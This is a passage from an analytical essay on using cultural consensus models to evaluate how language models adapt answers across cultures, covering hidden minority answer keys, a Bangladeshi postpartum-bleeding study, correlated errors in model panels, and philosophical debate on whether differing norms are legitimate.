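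Two members of the same group have a corrected match of D² on every question. Two people from different groups also have D² on the questions where their keys agree. On the reversed questions they match less often than guessers would, and their corrected match is −D². Over the whole questionnaire, agreement between the groups is therefore

(1 − q)D² − qD² = D²(1 − 2q)

The table of matches for N people now contains only two values, D² within groups and D²(1 − 2q) between them. A table like this has exactly two factors. Everyone has the same value on one of them, and its eigenvalue is ND²(1 − q). The other factor has positive values for one group and negative values for the other, and its eigenvalue is ND²q. As long as q is below one half, the eigenvalue ratio is

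(1 − q)/q

Competence cancels out of the ratio, so only the share of reversed questions matters. The same method gives the ratio for groups of unequal size. The table compares a 10–10 split with an 18–2 split.

| Share of questions with reversed answers | Ratio, 10 people and 10 | Ratio, 18 people and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| .10 | 9 | 29 |
| .20 | 4 | 15 |
| .25 | 3 | 13 |
| .50 | 1 | 9 |

Suppose ten Indonesians and ten Americans answer 80 questions about shared facts and 20 about customs on which their countries differ. The first factor's eigenvalue is four times the second's, so the usual 3-to-1 rule indicates one culture, even though the two countries' answers are opposite on a fifth of the questions. Other common checks don't reveal the difference either. Everyone has a positive loading on the first factor, and if their true competence is .8, the model estimates it at .72, which is still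 high.

The inferred key is unreliable on the 20 questions that matter because the group splits about evenly on each of them, so a few people's mistakes decide the answer. The model may still assign that answer a high probability. With everyone's competence estimated at .72, an 11-to-9 split gives the majority's answer a probability of .97.

A small minority is even harder to detect. With 18 people in one group and two in the other, the ratio never falls below 9, however many answers are reversed. If a fifth of the answers are reversed and everyone's true competence is .8, the model estimates competence at .80 for the majority and .51 for the two in the minority. Those two therefore appear to know less about the culture, although they know a different one equally well.

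Real ratios will be lower than these because guessing adds noise, which a longer questionnaire reduces without changing q. Consistent with this calculation, Anders and colleagues warn that an additional group may not produce a visible factor if it is small or if its key is very similar to the main one. The Guatemalan data also fit. If two groups of women disagreed about 14 of 27 diseases, q is .52 and the first two factors should be almost equal, and they were .23 and .20.

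The ratio rises again when q is above one half, because the factor that separates the groups is now the larger one. Mueller and Veinott found an extreme case in 19 US Senate votes from 2005 and 2006 that were important to the AFL-CIO, a federation of trade unions. The first factor was 25 times the size of the second, which would normally indicate an overwhelming consensus. But more than half of the senators had negative values on that factor, because the two parties tended to vote in opposite ways. Removing the minus signs from competence scores, as Pothugunta and Lalor do, hides this evidence of disagreement.

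Posterior predictive checks are better at detecting a second key because they compare the second factor with the noise that one key would produce, instead of with the size of the first factor. But they also apply to the questionnaire as a whole, so they can show that a second key exists without showing which questions it affects. In the Senate data, Mueller and Veinott had to compare the groups' answers vote by vote. Their program found four groups, two mainly Democratic and two Republican. The parties opposed each other on 11 votes, the two Republican groups differed on three, and the two Democratic groups differed on five.

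### Sorting question by question

Gürkan and Suchow (2024), in *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI*, made this kind of comparison using a 62-question survey about artificial intelligence, given to 2,105 American adults. The model found four groups, with 1,217, 504, 218 and 166 members. The researchers then ranked the questions by how much the four groups' answer keys varied. The most divisive question was whether it is responsible to automate manufacturing jobs. On a scale from 0 (irresponsible) to 1 (responsible), the groups' answers were .18, .75, .02 and .94.

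A ranking like this is a useful start, but it doesn't set how far apart two answers must be to count as different. It also gives a group of 166 people as much influence as a group of 1,217. The two smallest groups answered near opposite ends of the scale on all five questions that the paper lists as most controversial. They may hold strong, consistent views, or they may tend to tick one end of any scale.

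Evaluators of cultural steering usually know which groups they want to compare, such as Indonesians and Americans, so they can estimate an answer key for each country and measure agreement within and between countries. *Measuring Within- and Between-Group Agreement* (Weller and Baer, 2002) describes methods for this and applies them to beliefs about five illnesses in four Latino samples. Each question has four possible outcomes.

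In the first case, every group has the same key, as we would expect with the chemical symbol for gold. The evaluator then has no evidence that the answer should change between these groups, and can treat a change in the model's answer as possible over-adaptation. But this applies only to the groups in the study. People surveyed in Chicago and Boston might agree completely about when to open a present, but that would not be evidence about people in Jakarta. The shared answer could also be wrong.

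The second is that the groups have different answer keys. A language model should then vary its reports of what each group believes or does, but not necessarily its own assertions. The difference could come from a custom, a local fact or, as with the location of the IMF, a common mistake. All three produce the same pattern of agreement, so the evaluator needs other evidence to tell them apart.

With three or more groups, this second outcome includes cases where some groups share an answer key and others differ from them. In the survey about artificial intelligence, three of the four groups were very concerned that AI systems make decisions in ways people can't see, and the fourth was not. An evaluator should record which groups agree, because a language model steered toward each of the four groups should give the same answer for those three.

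The third is that people agree within one group but not within another. On an obscure rule of tennis, players probably have the right answer, and people who don't play have no answer of their own. With customs, the explanation may be different. One country may have a firm rule about presents, while another leaves the matter to each host. A model can state the rule for the first country, but for the second it should say that practice varies. It shouldn't apply the first country's rule to the second just because its answer is clearer.

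The fourth is that the members of every group disagree among themselves, so the evaluator has no answer key for grading the model. People may disagree about values, as they do about headscarves, or the question may be a matter of taste. It may also be a factual question that hardly anyone can answer, in which case the disagreement is no reason for a model to withhold the correct answer.

These outcomes depend on how the evaluator divides people into groups. Suppose half the people in each of two countries support a policy and half oppose it. Grouping people by country shows no agreement within either country, but a model that detects hidden groups may identify two clear answer keys, each with supporters in both countries. Gürkan and Suchow found that demographic features did not reliably predict group membership in either the AI survey or the leadership data. An evaluator should look for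 several answer keys within each country before treating the country's average answer as its culture's answer.

### Hard questions and disputed questions

People may split evenly on a question because they hold opposing views or because they are guessing. The percentages can be identical in both cases, so we need their answers to other questions to tell which is happening. When groups hold different views, the same people tend to agree with each other across several questions, a pattern that guessing doesn't produce.

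The Guatemalan replies show why counting answers isn't enough. The women split almost identically on the treatments for hepatitis (14 to 9) and amoebas (15 to 8), but Mueller and Veinott's groups agreed about hepatitis and disagreed about amoebas. On hepatitis, both groups were probably divided internally in much the same way. Two groups can therefore have the same average answer even if neither has a settled one, so an evaluator has to measure agreement within groups as well as between them.

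Estimating how hard each question is can help a consensus model distinguish difficulty from disagreement between groups. Anders and colleagues asked 18 students to estimate the probability of 30 future events, and a single answer key fitted their responses. One of the hardest questions was whether the US government would recognise same-sex marriage by the end of President Obama's term. The typical error on this question was about twice as large as on one about gun restrictions. The students' answers were widely scattered, but the model could explain this by difficulty, without adding a second group.

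If a model doesn't allow questions to differ in difficulty, it may fit extra groups to account for scattered answers. When Gürkan and Suchow treated all questions in the leadership data as equally difficult, the number of groups rose from six to eight, and people were spread more evenly among them. The three-group model that Anders and colleagues chose for the health survey also treats all 30 questions as equally difficult, so some of the differences between its groups may come from questions that people found hard to judge.

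Errors in the estimated keys can create false disputes too. Suppose two countries have identical keys for a set of true-false questions, and a researcher's estimate of each key is wrong on a random 5% of them. The two estimates will differ on 2 × .05 × .95, or 9.5%, of the questions, so about ten questions in a 100-question survey would look disputed when none were. Hard questions are the most likely to look disputed, because the data provide the least evidence about their answers.

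Evaluators can reduce this problem by offering a "don't know" option, so that fewer people guess. They can also ask the same people again later, as Boster did with manioc plants. People who hold a view should mostly repeat it, while guessers will often change their answers.

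## Does agreement show that an answer is true?

Heavy bleeding is the leading cause of maternal death worldwide, and its causes are a matter of medical fact. Sibley, Hruschka and colleagues used a consensus model to learn what people in a poor rural area believe about this bleeding (*Cultural Theories of Postpartum Bleeding in Matlab, Bangladesh*, 2009). About half of births there took place at home, where relatives, neighbours or traditional birth attendants had to recognise an emergency and decide whether to send for help.

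The researchers interviewed 80 local people to collect the terms they used for bleeding. They then asked 149 people 234 yes/no questions about the signs, causes and treatments of normal, excessive and scanty bleeding. The respondents were 98 lay women, 37 traditional attendants and 14 trained attendants, such as doctors, nurses and midwives.

### A shared mistake

Sibley and colleagues left out the trained attendants and fitted a one-key model to the other 135 people. The model passed the usual checks. The eigenvalue ratio was 5.5 in the paper's text and 5.9 in its abstract, everyone had a positive value on the first factor, and average competence was .59. Much of what these people agreed on was also correct. For example, nearly all said that excessive bleeding is forceful and continuous, makes a woman faint and needs an urgent response.

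But 82% also said that *alga batas*, or malevolent spirits, cause excessive bleeding, while none of the 14 trained attendants did. The table shows the share of each group that answered "yes" to this and four other questions.

| Question | Trained attendants | Traditional attendants | Lay women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do spirits cause excessive bleeding? | 0% | 78% | 84% |
| Does a retained placenta cause excessive bleeding? | 100% | 30% | 45% |
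| Does massaging the abdomen treat a womb that fails to contract? | 93% | 24% | 37% |
| Must a woman bleed after birth to cleanse the womb? | 29% | 95% | 92% |
| If spirits cause the bleeding, does the family go to a traditional healer? | 29% | 73% | 96% |

A consensus model would treat the answer about spirits as settled. If all 135 people had the average competence of .59, 111 "yes" answers against 24 "no" answers would give odds of about 10⁵¹ to 1 that "yes" is correct. The students in the test by Romney and colleagues made the same kind of mistake about Spartacus, but a mistake about haemorrhage can be fatal.

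Requiring stronger agreement would not filter out such errors. More than 90% of lay women and traditional attendants said that a woman needs to bleed after birth to cleanse her womb, a belief most of the trained attendants rejected. Fewer people, 84%, correctly said that continuous bleeding needs an urgent response.

The researchers also collected detailed accounts from 18 women who had bled heavily and from the people who cared for them. In several cases, people had delayed seeking help because they believed the bleeding was cleansing. One woman's mother and aunt said they had not realised, until she lost consciousness, that a mother could die from bleeding too much. The belief in spirits may have mattered less, since only one account gave spirits as the cause and only two families sought spiritual treatment from a traditional healer. An answer key can therefore be a poor guide to what people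 do in an emergency, even when it accurately records what they say in an interview.

Grading a language model against this key would reward the mistake, as with the IMF question. Sibley and colleagues suggest a health message that takes the belief into account without endorsing it, by saying that excessive bleeding needs immediate skilled care whatever the cause, including *alga batas*.

### Disagreement about matters of fact

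Inferring from disagreement that a question has no single answer is equally risky. All 14 trained attendants said that a retained placenta, one that stays in the womb after the birth, causes excessive bleeding, which is the medical answer. Only 41% of the 135 people without professional training said so, and that split alone would make the question look contested.

The same people gave widely different figures for how much blood loss at birth threatens a woman's life. The average was about 2.65 litres, with a standard deviation of 2 litres. Clinicians define postpartum haemorrhage as a loss of half a litre or more.

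Questions of plain fact can also fail the eigenvalue test. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (McCoy and Prelec, 2017) reports eigenvalue ratios for several sets of questions with known answers. In one set, students judged whether the largest city in each US state is its capital. The ratio was 2.76 for a class at MIT and 2.62 for a group at Princeton, both below the conventional threshold of 3. A third group reached 3.32.

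The ratio also depends on who answers. When 20 art professionals and 20 MIT students with no training in art history judged the prices of the same 90 artworks, the ratio was 8.92 for the professionals and 2.7 for the students. An evaluator who saw only the students' answers might conclude that the prices were a matter of opinion.

In Matlab, where trained attendants disagreed with everyone else about bleeding, Hruschka and colleagues looked for more than one answer key and found two, one associated with traditional attendants and the other with trained ones. This shows that two groups can each hold coherent beliefs about a question to which medicine has one answer. An evaluator who assumed that a second key always indicates a contested norm would wrongly classify the causes of haemorrhage as local custom.

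A person may also draw on both answer keys, which a model that assigns each person to a single group can't represent. Hruschka and colleagues therefore wanted to measure how much each person uses each one. Answers collected by Sibley and colleagues suggest that people do mix them. When asked what treats excessive bleeding, 95% of those without professional training accepted tablets and 90% accepted saline, while only 32% accepted amulets or blessings. When the question specified that spirits had caused the bleeding, 91% accepted amulets or blessings and only 36% accepted tablets.

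The two keys also overlapped heavily. Trained attendants differed significantly from lay women on 20 of the 234 questions and from traditional attendants on 15. The true numbers are probably higher, because the researchers used a very strict statistical threshold and had only 14 trained attendants. Even so, the overlap could easily hide the disagreement. The formula in the previous section gives an eigenvalue ratio of about 11 for two equally large groups with opposite answers to 20 of 234 questions, before any noise from guessing.

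### When agreement counts as evidence

The classic argument for trusting agreement is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose people choose between two answers, and each is right with the same probability, p, independently of the others. If p is above one half, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows. With 135 people and p = .6, the majority is right about 99% of the time.

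If p is .4 instead, the majority of those 135 people is right only about 1% of the time. An evaluator therefore can't use the theorem to decide whether to trust a group on a particular question, because that depends on whether p is above one half, which is what the evaluator wants to find out.

Independence matters too. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of voters who are right when there is an average correlation, ρ, between any two voters' being right:

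variance = [p(1 − p)/N] × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

The variance shrinks towards zero as the number of voters, N, grows if their votes are uncorrelated, but with a positive correlation ρ it never falls below p(1 − p)ρ. N correlated voters are therefore worth N/[1 + (N − 1)ρ] independent ones. If ρ is .2, a group of 135 is worth about five independent people, and no group of any size is worth more than five. The answers of women who learned about childbirth from the same relatives and neighbours may well be correlated in this way.

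Language models have the same problem, which matters to anyone hoping to replace human respondents with a panel of models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. The best single model was right on 90.5%.

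These shared errors can come from similar habits of answering as well as from shared knowledge, so two models can agree even when there is nothing to know. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) showed models strings of 32 random characters and made them choose A, B, C or D. No choice was correct, but some pairs of models still matched more often than chance, with correlations as high as .35.

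### Anchor questions

One remedy is to include anchor questions, whose answers the evaluator knows from a source other than the respondents. The evaluator can use them to check how often a group's key is right and give more weight to respondents who do well on them.

This works well for language models when the anchors resemble the other questions. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares groups of five models with their best members across ten benchmarks. The researchers picked the best member using half of the questions and scored it on the rest, where it answered 84.7% correctly. The average member scored 65.5%, a majority vote 72.4%, and a plurality vote, which takes the most common answer even without a majority, 78.1%. Using questions with known answers to pick one model can therefore give more accurate results than having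 all five vote.

Another way to use anchors is to keep all the voters and weight them by accuracy. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) reports that, for groups of the strongest models, this weighted vote did about as well as a more complex rule that accounts for correlations among the models' answers.

The Matlab replies show the main limitation of anchors. If an evaluator had used questions about the signs of excessive bleeding as anchors, the lay women would have done extremely well, since all but a few knew that it causes weakness, pallor and faintness. The evaluator would have had good reason to trust their key, including its answer about spirits. Anchors about the placenta would have given the opposite impression. An evaluator therefore needs anchors for each kind of belief in the questionnaire, especially those where a popular mistake is likely.

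A short set of anchors can also miss rare errors. If a group's key is wrong on 5% of questions, there is a 36% chance that it will be right on all of 20 randomly chosen anchors. A 95% chance of catching at least one error requires 59 anchors. Even then, the anchors can only be used to estimate how reliable the key is overall, not to find the other wrong answers.

For evaluative questions about contested norms, there may be no anchors at all.

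### Weighting by outside expertise

An evaluator could instead rely on people with relevant training. In Matlab, this gives the right answer about spirits, but only if the evaluator keeps the trained attendants' replies separate. In a pooled vote, the 14 attendants would face a net majority of 87 votes against them. To tie the vote, each attendant would need a weight equivalent to odds of more than 4,500 to 1 of being right. The pooled model gives no basis for such weights, because it measures competence by agreement with everyone else.

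The replies alone can't justify trusting the trained attendants. The attendants matched each other on an average of 78% of questions, compared with 67% for unrelated pairs, but people who attended the same courses could agree that closely even if the courses were wrong. Medical evidence supports their answer about the placenta, and an evaluator could consult it directly.

Expertise also has to fit the question. The last row of the table covers a descriptive question, what families do when they blame spirits. Nearly all the lay women said that families go to a traditional healer, while most of the trained attendants said they don't. A medical education doesn't make someone an authority on what families do, and the lay women may well know better. An evaluator who replaced the whole local key with the trained attendants' key could correct the answers about causes but introduce errors about customs.

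### Asking people to predict each other's answers

The methods described so far require some knowledge from outside the group. Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed a way to find a correct minority answer without such knowledge. Each person answers the question and also predicts how many others will give each answer. The method selects the *surprisingly popular* answer, which is the one that receives more votes than people predicted on average.

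McCoy and Prelec use the example "Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania?" The capital is Harrisburg, but Philadelphia is larger and better known. To adapt numbers from their paper, suppose that 80% of people would think Philadelphia was the capital if it were, and that 70% think so even though it isn't. Most people would then wrongly answer "yes."

Suppose also that everyone knows these two percentages and starts from even odds. People who think Philadelphia is the capital should put the probability that it is at .8/(.8 + .7), or .53. They should predict that .53 × 80% + .47 × 70%, or about 75%, will say "yes". People who think it isn't should put the probability at .2/(.2 + .3), or .40, and predict 74%. The average prediction is about 75%, but only 70% say "yes". "No" is more popular than predicted, so the rule selects it. If Philadelphia were the capital, 80% would say "yes", the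 average prediction would still be about 75%, and the rule would select "yes".

McCoy and Prelec built this reasoning into a statistical model, the possible worlds model, which also allows for noise in people's votes and predictions. They tested it on 490 questions with known answers from seven studies. The questions covered state capitals, art prices, trivia, and photographs of skin lesions that dermatologists judged to be benign or malignant. The model made 27% fewer errors than majority vote when applied to each question separately. It made 20% fewer errors than averaging people's stated probabilities on the 210 questions for which they had given their confidence. The simpler surprisingly popular rule gave nearly the same answers as the model.

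A Bayesian version of CCT, which used only the votes, did almost as well on most of the studies. But its success depended partly on how the researchers worded the questions. In the state-capital studies, the named city was always the largest in its state, so the tempting mistake was usually to say "true". CCT models each person's tendency to say "true" when guessing, so it could partly correct for this mistake by treating it as that tendency.

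McCoy and Prelec then reversed the coding of half the questions in each study, as if the statements had said that the city was *not* the capital. CCT's agreement with the correct answers, after allowing for chance, fell to about zero in four of the seven studies. The possible worlds model's results hardly changed. An evaluator who uses CCT on true-false questions could repeat this check without new interviews.

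Predictions help only if people have some idea how common a belief would be if it were false. Both the rule and the model assume that everyone has the same background knowledge about this. McCoy and Prelec acknowledge that the assumption is not strictly true, and it is especially doubtful across cultures. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which applies a related method to language models, calls it the biggest barrier to practical use, because people have different life experiences and models may learn from different cultures' data. Sibley and colleagues did not ask for predictions, so nobody knows whether using them would have worked in Matlab. A woman who has never heard anyone question the role of spirits would have little basis for a useful prediction.

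The rule also gives an answer when no correct one exists. In a well-known psychology experiment, about half of the students said they would wear a sign reading "Repent" around campus. Those who agreed predicted that 61% of other students would agree, and those who refused predicted 30%. The average prediction is about 45%, so wearing the sign is surprisingly popular. This shows that students underestimated how many would agree, but it doesn't make wearing the sign the right choice. The rule could also detect that people misjudge their neighbours' opinions about headscarves or presents without settling the question.

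The method has not worked well with panels of language models. In *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, Liu had four models judge 871 code-review items. The surprisingly popular rule and several related ones were each about one percentage point less accurate than majority vote, although their probabilities were better calibrated. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues pooled 125 answers per question from five open-weight models and found no rule that consistently improved accuracy. Choosing the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80% of the time on a set of expert-level questions, but no better than chance on other sets. The rule depends on an informed minority who can predict the majority's mistake, and these models rarely included one.

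### Does agreement even show a shared culture?

A more radical objection is that a consensus model may fail at its original task, which was to describe a group's culture. Aunger (1999), in *Against Idealism/Contra Consensus*, tested the method on interviews about food avoidance with 450 people in the Ituri Forest, in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. He repeated the analysis with changes to the data, such as leaving out the youngest people, selecting certain questions or coding the answers differently.

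The answer key changed significantly each time. Even random samples of different sizes from one ethnic group produced keys that varied almost as much as keys from different ethnic groups. Aunger could also easily construct a sample that failed the test for consensus, although his other analyses indicated that the beliefs were shared. He concluded that the method gives researchers no way to choose among the keys.

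He also argued that a group's level of agreement doesn't always show whether its members share a culture. In a study by Boster and Weller, Americans classified foods as "hot" or "cold" in the sense of traditional medicine. They agreed with each other as much as members of a group that has such a tradition, apparently because they interpreted the unfamiliar task in the same way, judging by spiciness and serving temperature. In other communities, people learn hot-cold beliefs from one another but disagree too much to pass the test.

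Aunger would therefore call a belief cultural if people learn it from others, no matter how many people hold it. He recommends studying how beliefs spread and, wherever possible, describing a group by the full distribution of its answers. He also objects that a single answer key can hide how powerful members influence what everyone else says, and that scoring people on "competence" treats dissent as a deficiency.

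Some of Aunger's evidence is open to challenge. He concedes that his choices of samples and codings broke the unwritten rules of consensus research, and that its advocates would not accept all his alternative results. Removing the youngest people also changes the population, so a different answer key may reflect a real difference between generations. The variation between random samples is harder to dismiss.

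The criticism that the method hides variation applies to some uses more than others. Gatewood's *Cultural Models, Consensus Analysis, and the Social Organization of Knowledge* (2012) describes it as a way to measure both how much people share and how their knowledge is distributed. Comparing pairs of respondents, as was done in Matlab, is another way to study variation, and Aunger exempts it from his criticism because it doesn't measure people against an idealised key. Models with several keys go further in accounting for variation. None of these approaches can distinguish the Americans' agreement about hot and cold foods from a shared tradition, because the answers look the same. To tell the two apart, an evaluator would have to ask people whether they had met the question before and where they had learned the answer.

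Evaluators can at least measure how much an answer key depends on the sample by randomly splitting each country's respondents into two halves and estimating a key from each half. Suppose the Indonesian and American keys differ on 12% of questions. If the keys from the two American halves differ on 10%, most of the apparent difference between the countries could be sampling noise, although half-samples exaggerate the noise somewhat because they are smaller.

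## When is a difference in norms legitimate?

Once an evaluator has ruled out sampling noise as the reason two countries' answer keys differ on a norm, the evaluator knows what people in each country endorse. The difference is *legitimate*, as the word is used here, if each group may live by its own norm without doing wrong. Deciding whether that is so requires a moral judgement, which agreement statistics cannot supply.

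If 90 people in a town of 100 want to bar the other ten from the public well, and everyone's competence is .8, a consensus model gives odds of about 10⁷⁶ to 1 that "bar them" is the town's answer. That figure measures only confidence about what the town thinks. The ten could accept the figure and still deny that anyone has the right to keep them from the water.

Philosophers disagree about what would make the ten right, and their positions lead to different conclusions about conflicting answer keys.

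### Relativism and realism

Moral relativists hold that a moral judgement is true or false only relative to the traditions, convictions or practices of some group. On this view, "Polygamy is wrong" can be true relative to one society and false relative to another. Their best argument starts from disagreements that persist when both sides know the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) describes how the philosopher David Wong contrasts moralities centred on family and community with those centred on individual rights. People raised in each may reason equally well from the same information, yet rank duty to parents and personal freedom differently. If neither evidence nor logic can settle the disagreement, relativists see little reason to think one ranking is correct for everyone.

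Even an evaluator who accepts moral relativism need not treat each country's answer key as the moral truth for that country. Relativists can say that moral truth depends on a society's fundamental standards, which its members may misapply. For example, opponents of slavery in the United States before the Civil War could appeal to values that Americans already held, and a survey showing majority support for slavery would not have refuted their argument.

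Relativists also have to say which group's norms apply to a person. Someone's nation and religion may take opposite views on abortion, and surveys of both won't show which view binds that person. Dissidents are a harder problem, because if moral truth is whatever a society accepts, anyone who challenges its basic standards is automatically mistaken. Some relativists trace those standards to an agreement among the society's members. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, when a few people hold great power, the others may agree only out of prudence, and it isn't obvious that such an agreement has any moral authority.

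Moral realists, whom the Encyclopedia calls objectivists, hold that moral judgements are true or false for everyone, so when two groups contradict each other, at least one is wrong. The best argument for this view comes from cases such as the Holocaust, which was wrong whatever code its perpetrators followed. Realists say we have more reason to believe the Holocaust was wrong than to accept any philosophical argument against it. They can also explain why the abolition of slavery was progress rather than just change.

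Realists add that many moral disagreements are really about facts. The families in Matlab who delayed calling for help believed the bleeding was cleansing, so they may have valued mothers' lives as much as doctors did.

Realists have difficulty identifying who has made the error. They disagree about which moral theory is right, and it is easier to accuse the other side of bias than to prove it. So even if realism is true, a conflict between two answer keys shows only that at least one of them is wrong.

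Several philosophers combine the two views. Wong thinks that more than one morality can be true, but that human nature and the need for cooperation rule many out. Philippa Foot held that some moral truths are objective, including that the Nazi attempt to exterminate the Jews was wrong, but that some disputes between societies have no absolute answer. An evaluator who takes a mixed position needs a way to decide which differences between countries to accept and which to reject.

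### Disagreement without a mistake

In *Faultless Disagreement*, Kölbel describes disagreements in which one person believes a proposition, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. In his example, Olivia thinks Matisse was a better artist than Picasso, Felicity thinks the opposite, and both know the paintings well. He thinks most people accept that such disagreements exist.

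A short argument seems to show that two people can't disagree without one of them being mistaken. Olivia believes Matisse was better, and Felicity believes he wasn't. Either he was or he wasn't, so one of them believes something untrue, which is a mistake. The same reasoning applies to every other disagreement.

A realist can accept this and say that either Olivia or Felicity is wrong, even if nobody can find out which. Kölbel objects that this doesn't explain why we treat some topics so differently from others. Two people who disagree about how many others are in a room assume that someone has miscounted, but they don't assume that someone is mistaken when they disagree about whether sardines are tasty.

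Another response is that Olivia means only that she prefers Matisse, in which case she and Felicity don't disagree. But suppose Olivia looks at more paintings and changes her mind. She may now say that her old belief that Matisse was better was false, even though she did prefer him at the time. So believing that Matisse is better can't be the same as believing that she prefers him.

Kölbel's own solution is to make truth relative to a perspective. A belief is then a mistake only if it is untrue from the believer's perspective. On some questions, such as the number of chairs in a room, the same answer has to be true from everyone's perspective. Other questions are "discretionary", and we learn which ones as we learn to talk. A teacher will correct a child who miscounts the chairs but not one who finds chocolate ice cream delicious.

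Wright (2021), in *Alethic pluralism, deflationism, and faultless disagreement*, argues that relativism doesn't explain how two people can disagree without either being at fault. Suppose Felicity and Olivia disagree. If Felicity judges Olivia's belief from her own perspective, it is false, so Olivia is at fault. If we judge each belief from its owner's perspective, both are true, but then they no longer disagree, just as a person in New York who says the weather is hot doesn't disagree with a person in Scotland who says it is cool. Wright suggests instead that, in matters of basic taste, calling a view "false" only records one's disagreement with it and doesn't imply that anyone is at fault.

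Some philosophers also separate error from blame. Davis (2014) argues that two people with all the relevant information and the same standards can disagree without either being at fault in their reasoning, even though only one is right. *Faultless Moral Disagreement* similarly argues that moral realists can accept faultless disagreements if "faultless" refers to how people formed their beliefs. Kölbel finds this kind of view puzzling because it implies that a flawless method can produce a false belief.

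### Must somebody have made a mistake?

Wright's *Truth and Objectivity* (1992) proposes a test for telling subjects like arithmetic from subjects like taste. As Rumfitt summarises it in *Truth Wronged* (1995), a subject has *cognitive command* if we can know in advance that any difference of opinion about it must come from a cognitive shortcoming, such as ignorance, inattention or prejudice. Wright makes exceptions for some cases, including vague statements.

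The size of a tip passes this test because if two diners agree to leave 12% but arrive at different amounts, at least one of them has made a mistake. Wright (1995), in *Truth in Ethics*, compares such cases to two photographs of the same scene. If the photographs conflict, one of the cameras must have malfunctioned or someone must have misused it. A disagreement about whether sushi is delicious needn't involve a mistake by anyone.

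CCT takes it for granted that a mistake is always involved. In the basic model, a respondent either knows the group's answer or guesses. With competence D and L possible answers, the chance that a respondent departs from the answer key is therefore

P(departure) = (1 − D)(L − 1)/L

This is zero when D is 1, so every departure comes from a lack of knowledge. The formula has no term for people who know the group's answer and reject it.

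That is reasonable for descriptive questions. A visitor who thinks that Indonesian hosts usually open presents at once is wrong about the custom. But an Indonesian who thinks that hosts *should* open them at once may know the custom well, and CCT would still lower this person's estimated competence as if they didn't.

An evaluator can separate dissent from ignorance by asking each respondent what they think and what most people in the group think. Someone who reports the majority view correctly but rejects it is a dissenter. McCoy and Prelec used the predictions they collected to look for correct minority answers, but those predictions could also separate dissent from ignorance.

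Wright's own test is whether a disagreement *must* involve a mistake, not whether it usually does, so no survey can carry it out. Wright suspects that morality fails the test. He accepts that many moral disagreements come from confusion, factual ignorance or prejudice, but he doubts that all do. His examples include disputes about sexual morality, the moral status of animals and mercy killing.

Wright holds that a position can be illegitimate even when nobody has made a cognitive mistake. Someone can have all the facts right and still show a *moral* shortcoming, which others can recognise only from a moral point of view. An example would be a townsman who knows exactly how badly the ten people need the well and doesn't care. Wright's test can help an evaluator decide where dissent implies ignorance, but it can't show which norms are legitimate.

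In *Disagreement, Cognitive Command, and the Indexicality of Moral Truth*, Reichardt (2015) uses the same test against relativists. He argues that they treat disagreements between cultures differently from disagreements within one, and that this distinction is incoherent. Evaluators who use one answer key per country risk making a similar distinction by counting an Indonesian who departs from the Indonesian key as wrong, but an American who gives the same answer as merely different.

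### Conventions, tastes and norms that affect other people

Some differences are easier to judge by looking at what a norm does and to whom. Which side of the road to drive on is a pure convention. Either side works as long as everyone chooses the same one, so people should keep right in France because other drivers there do. Local agreement helps to make the answer correct, so a consensus model is useful here because it measures that agreement. Customs about presents are similar but looser, since a host who ignores them may hurt a guest's feelings but won't put anyone in danger. These differences between countries are legitimate because each custom serves its purpose and nobody loses much by it.

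Matters of taste don't require even local agreement, though agreement affects what people say. Wright describes a diner who says the sushi is delicious, finds that his companions all regret ordering it, and then says instead that he, at least, is enjoying it. He gives up the general claim even though he has learnt nothing new about the sushi itself.

Wright also gives an example of a shared reaction that turned out to be wrong. The comedian Tommy Cooper slid down the stage curtain during a trick, and most of the audience laughed until they realised he was having a heart attack, which killed him. A survey taken during the laughter would have found a strong consensus that his fall was funny.

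Other norms determine what happens to people who never accepted them, as when adults cut girls' genitals or a state punishes blasphemy. Lack of consent alone doesn't make a norm illegitimate, since few people individually consent to a speed limit and parents make decisions for small children. But while people's agreement on a rule is a reason to let them keep it when it binds only themselves, their agreement isn't enough when others bear the burden.

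Suppose 18 of every 20 people in a country support prison sentences for blasphemy, and the law mainly affects the other two, who belong to a minority faith. As in the earlier 18–2 example, the eigenvalue ratio could still indicate a single culture, and the model could score the minority as less competent. An evaluator could then correctly report strong national support for the punishment but treat the objections of the people most at risk as a lack of knowledge.

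Surveying the minority separately would correct the description, but it wouldn't settle whether the blasphemy law is legitimate. A minority can object to a norm because it harms them or because it ends their unfair privilege, as abolition did for slaveholders. People harmed by a norm may also endorse it, because they fear the consequences of objecting or have never seen an alternative. To judge the law, we have to ask what it does to the people it punishes and whether anything could justify that.

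### Human rights as a limit

Many people would allow groups to differ on anything that leaves basic human rights intact. This limit protects even small minorities, both from their own community and from outsiders. The philosopher David Copp, who also holds a mixed position, offers one reason for it. He argues that any justified moral code must promote people's basic needs, such as physical survival, self-respect and friendship, because even minimal rational agency depends on them. On this view, the ten townspeople have a claim to water even if the other 90 vote to deny it.

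The objection is that this limit is itself contested. In 1947, while the United Nations was debating universal human rights, the American Anthropological Association declared that moral values are relative to cultures and that nobody can show one culture's values to be better than another's. Wong's contrast raises the same problem. If a morality centred on rights is only one of the world's main approaches, people from a tradition centred on family and community may see the limit as someone else's norm. For example, a government that restricts the press for the good of the community may not share the value its foreign critics appeal to.

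Defenders can reply that this objection assumes a culture has a single view. Journalists in that country may want a free press as much as foreigners do. Some anthropologists have since come to advocate human rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the argument that the international human-rights movement is evidence of substantial moral agreement between societies.

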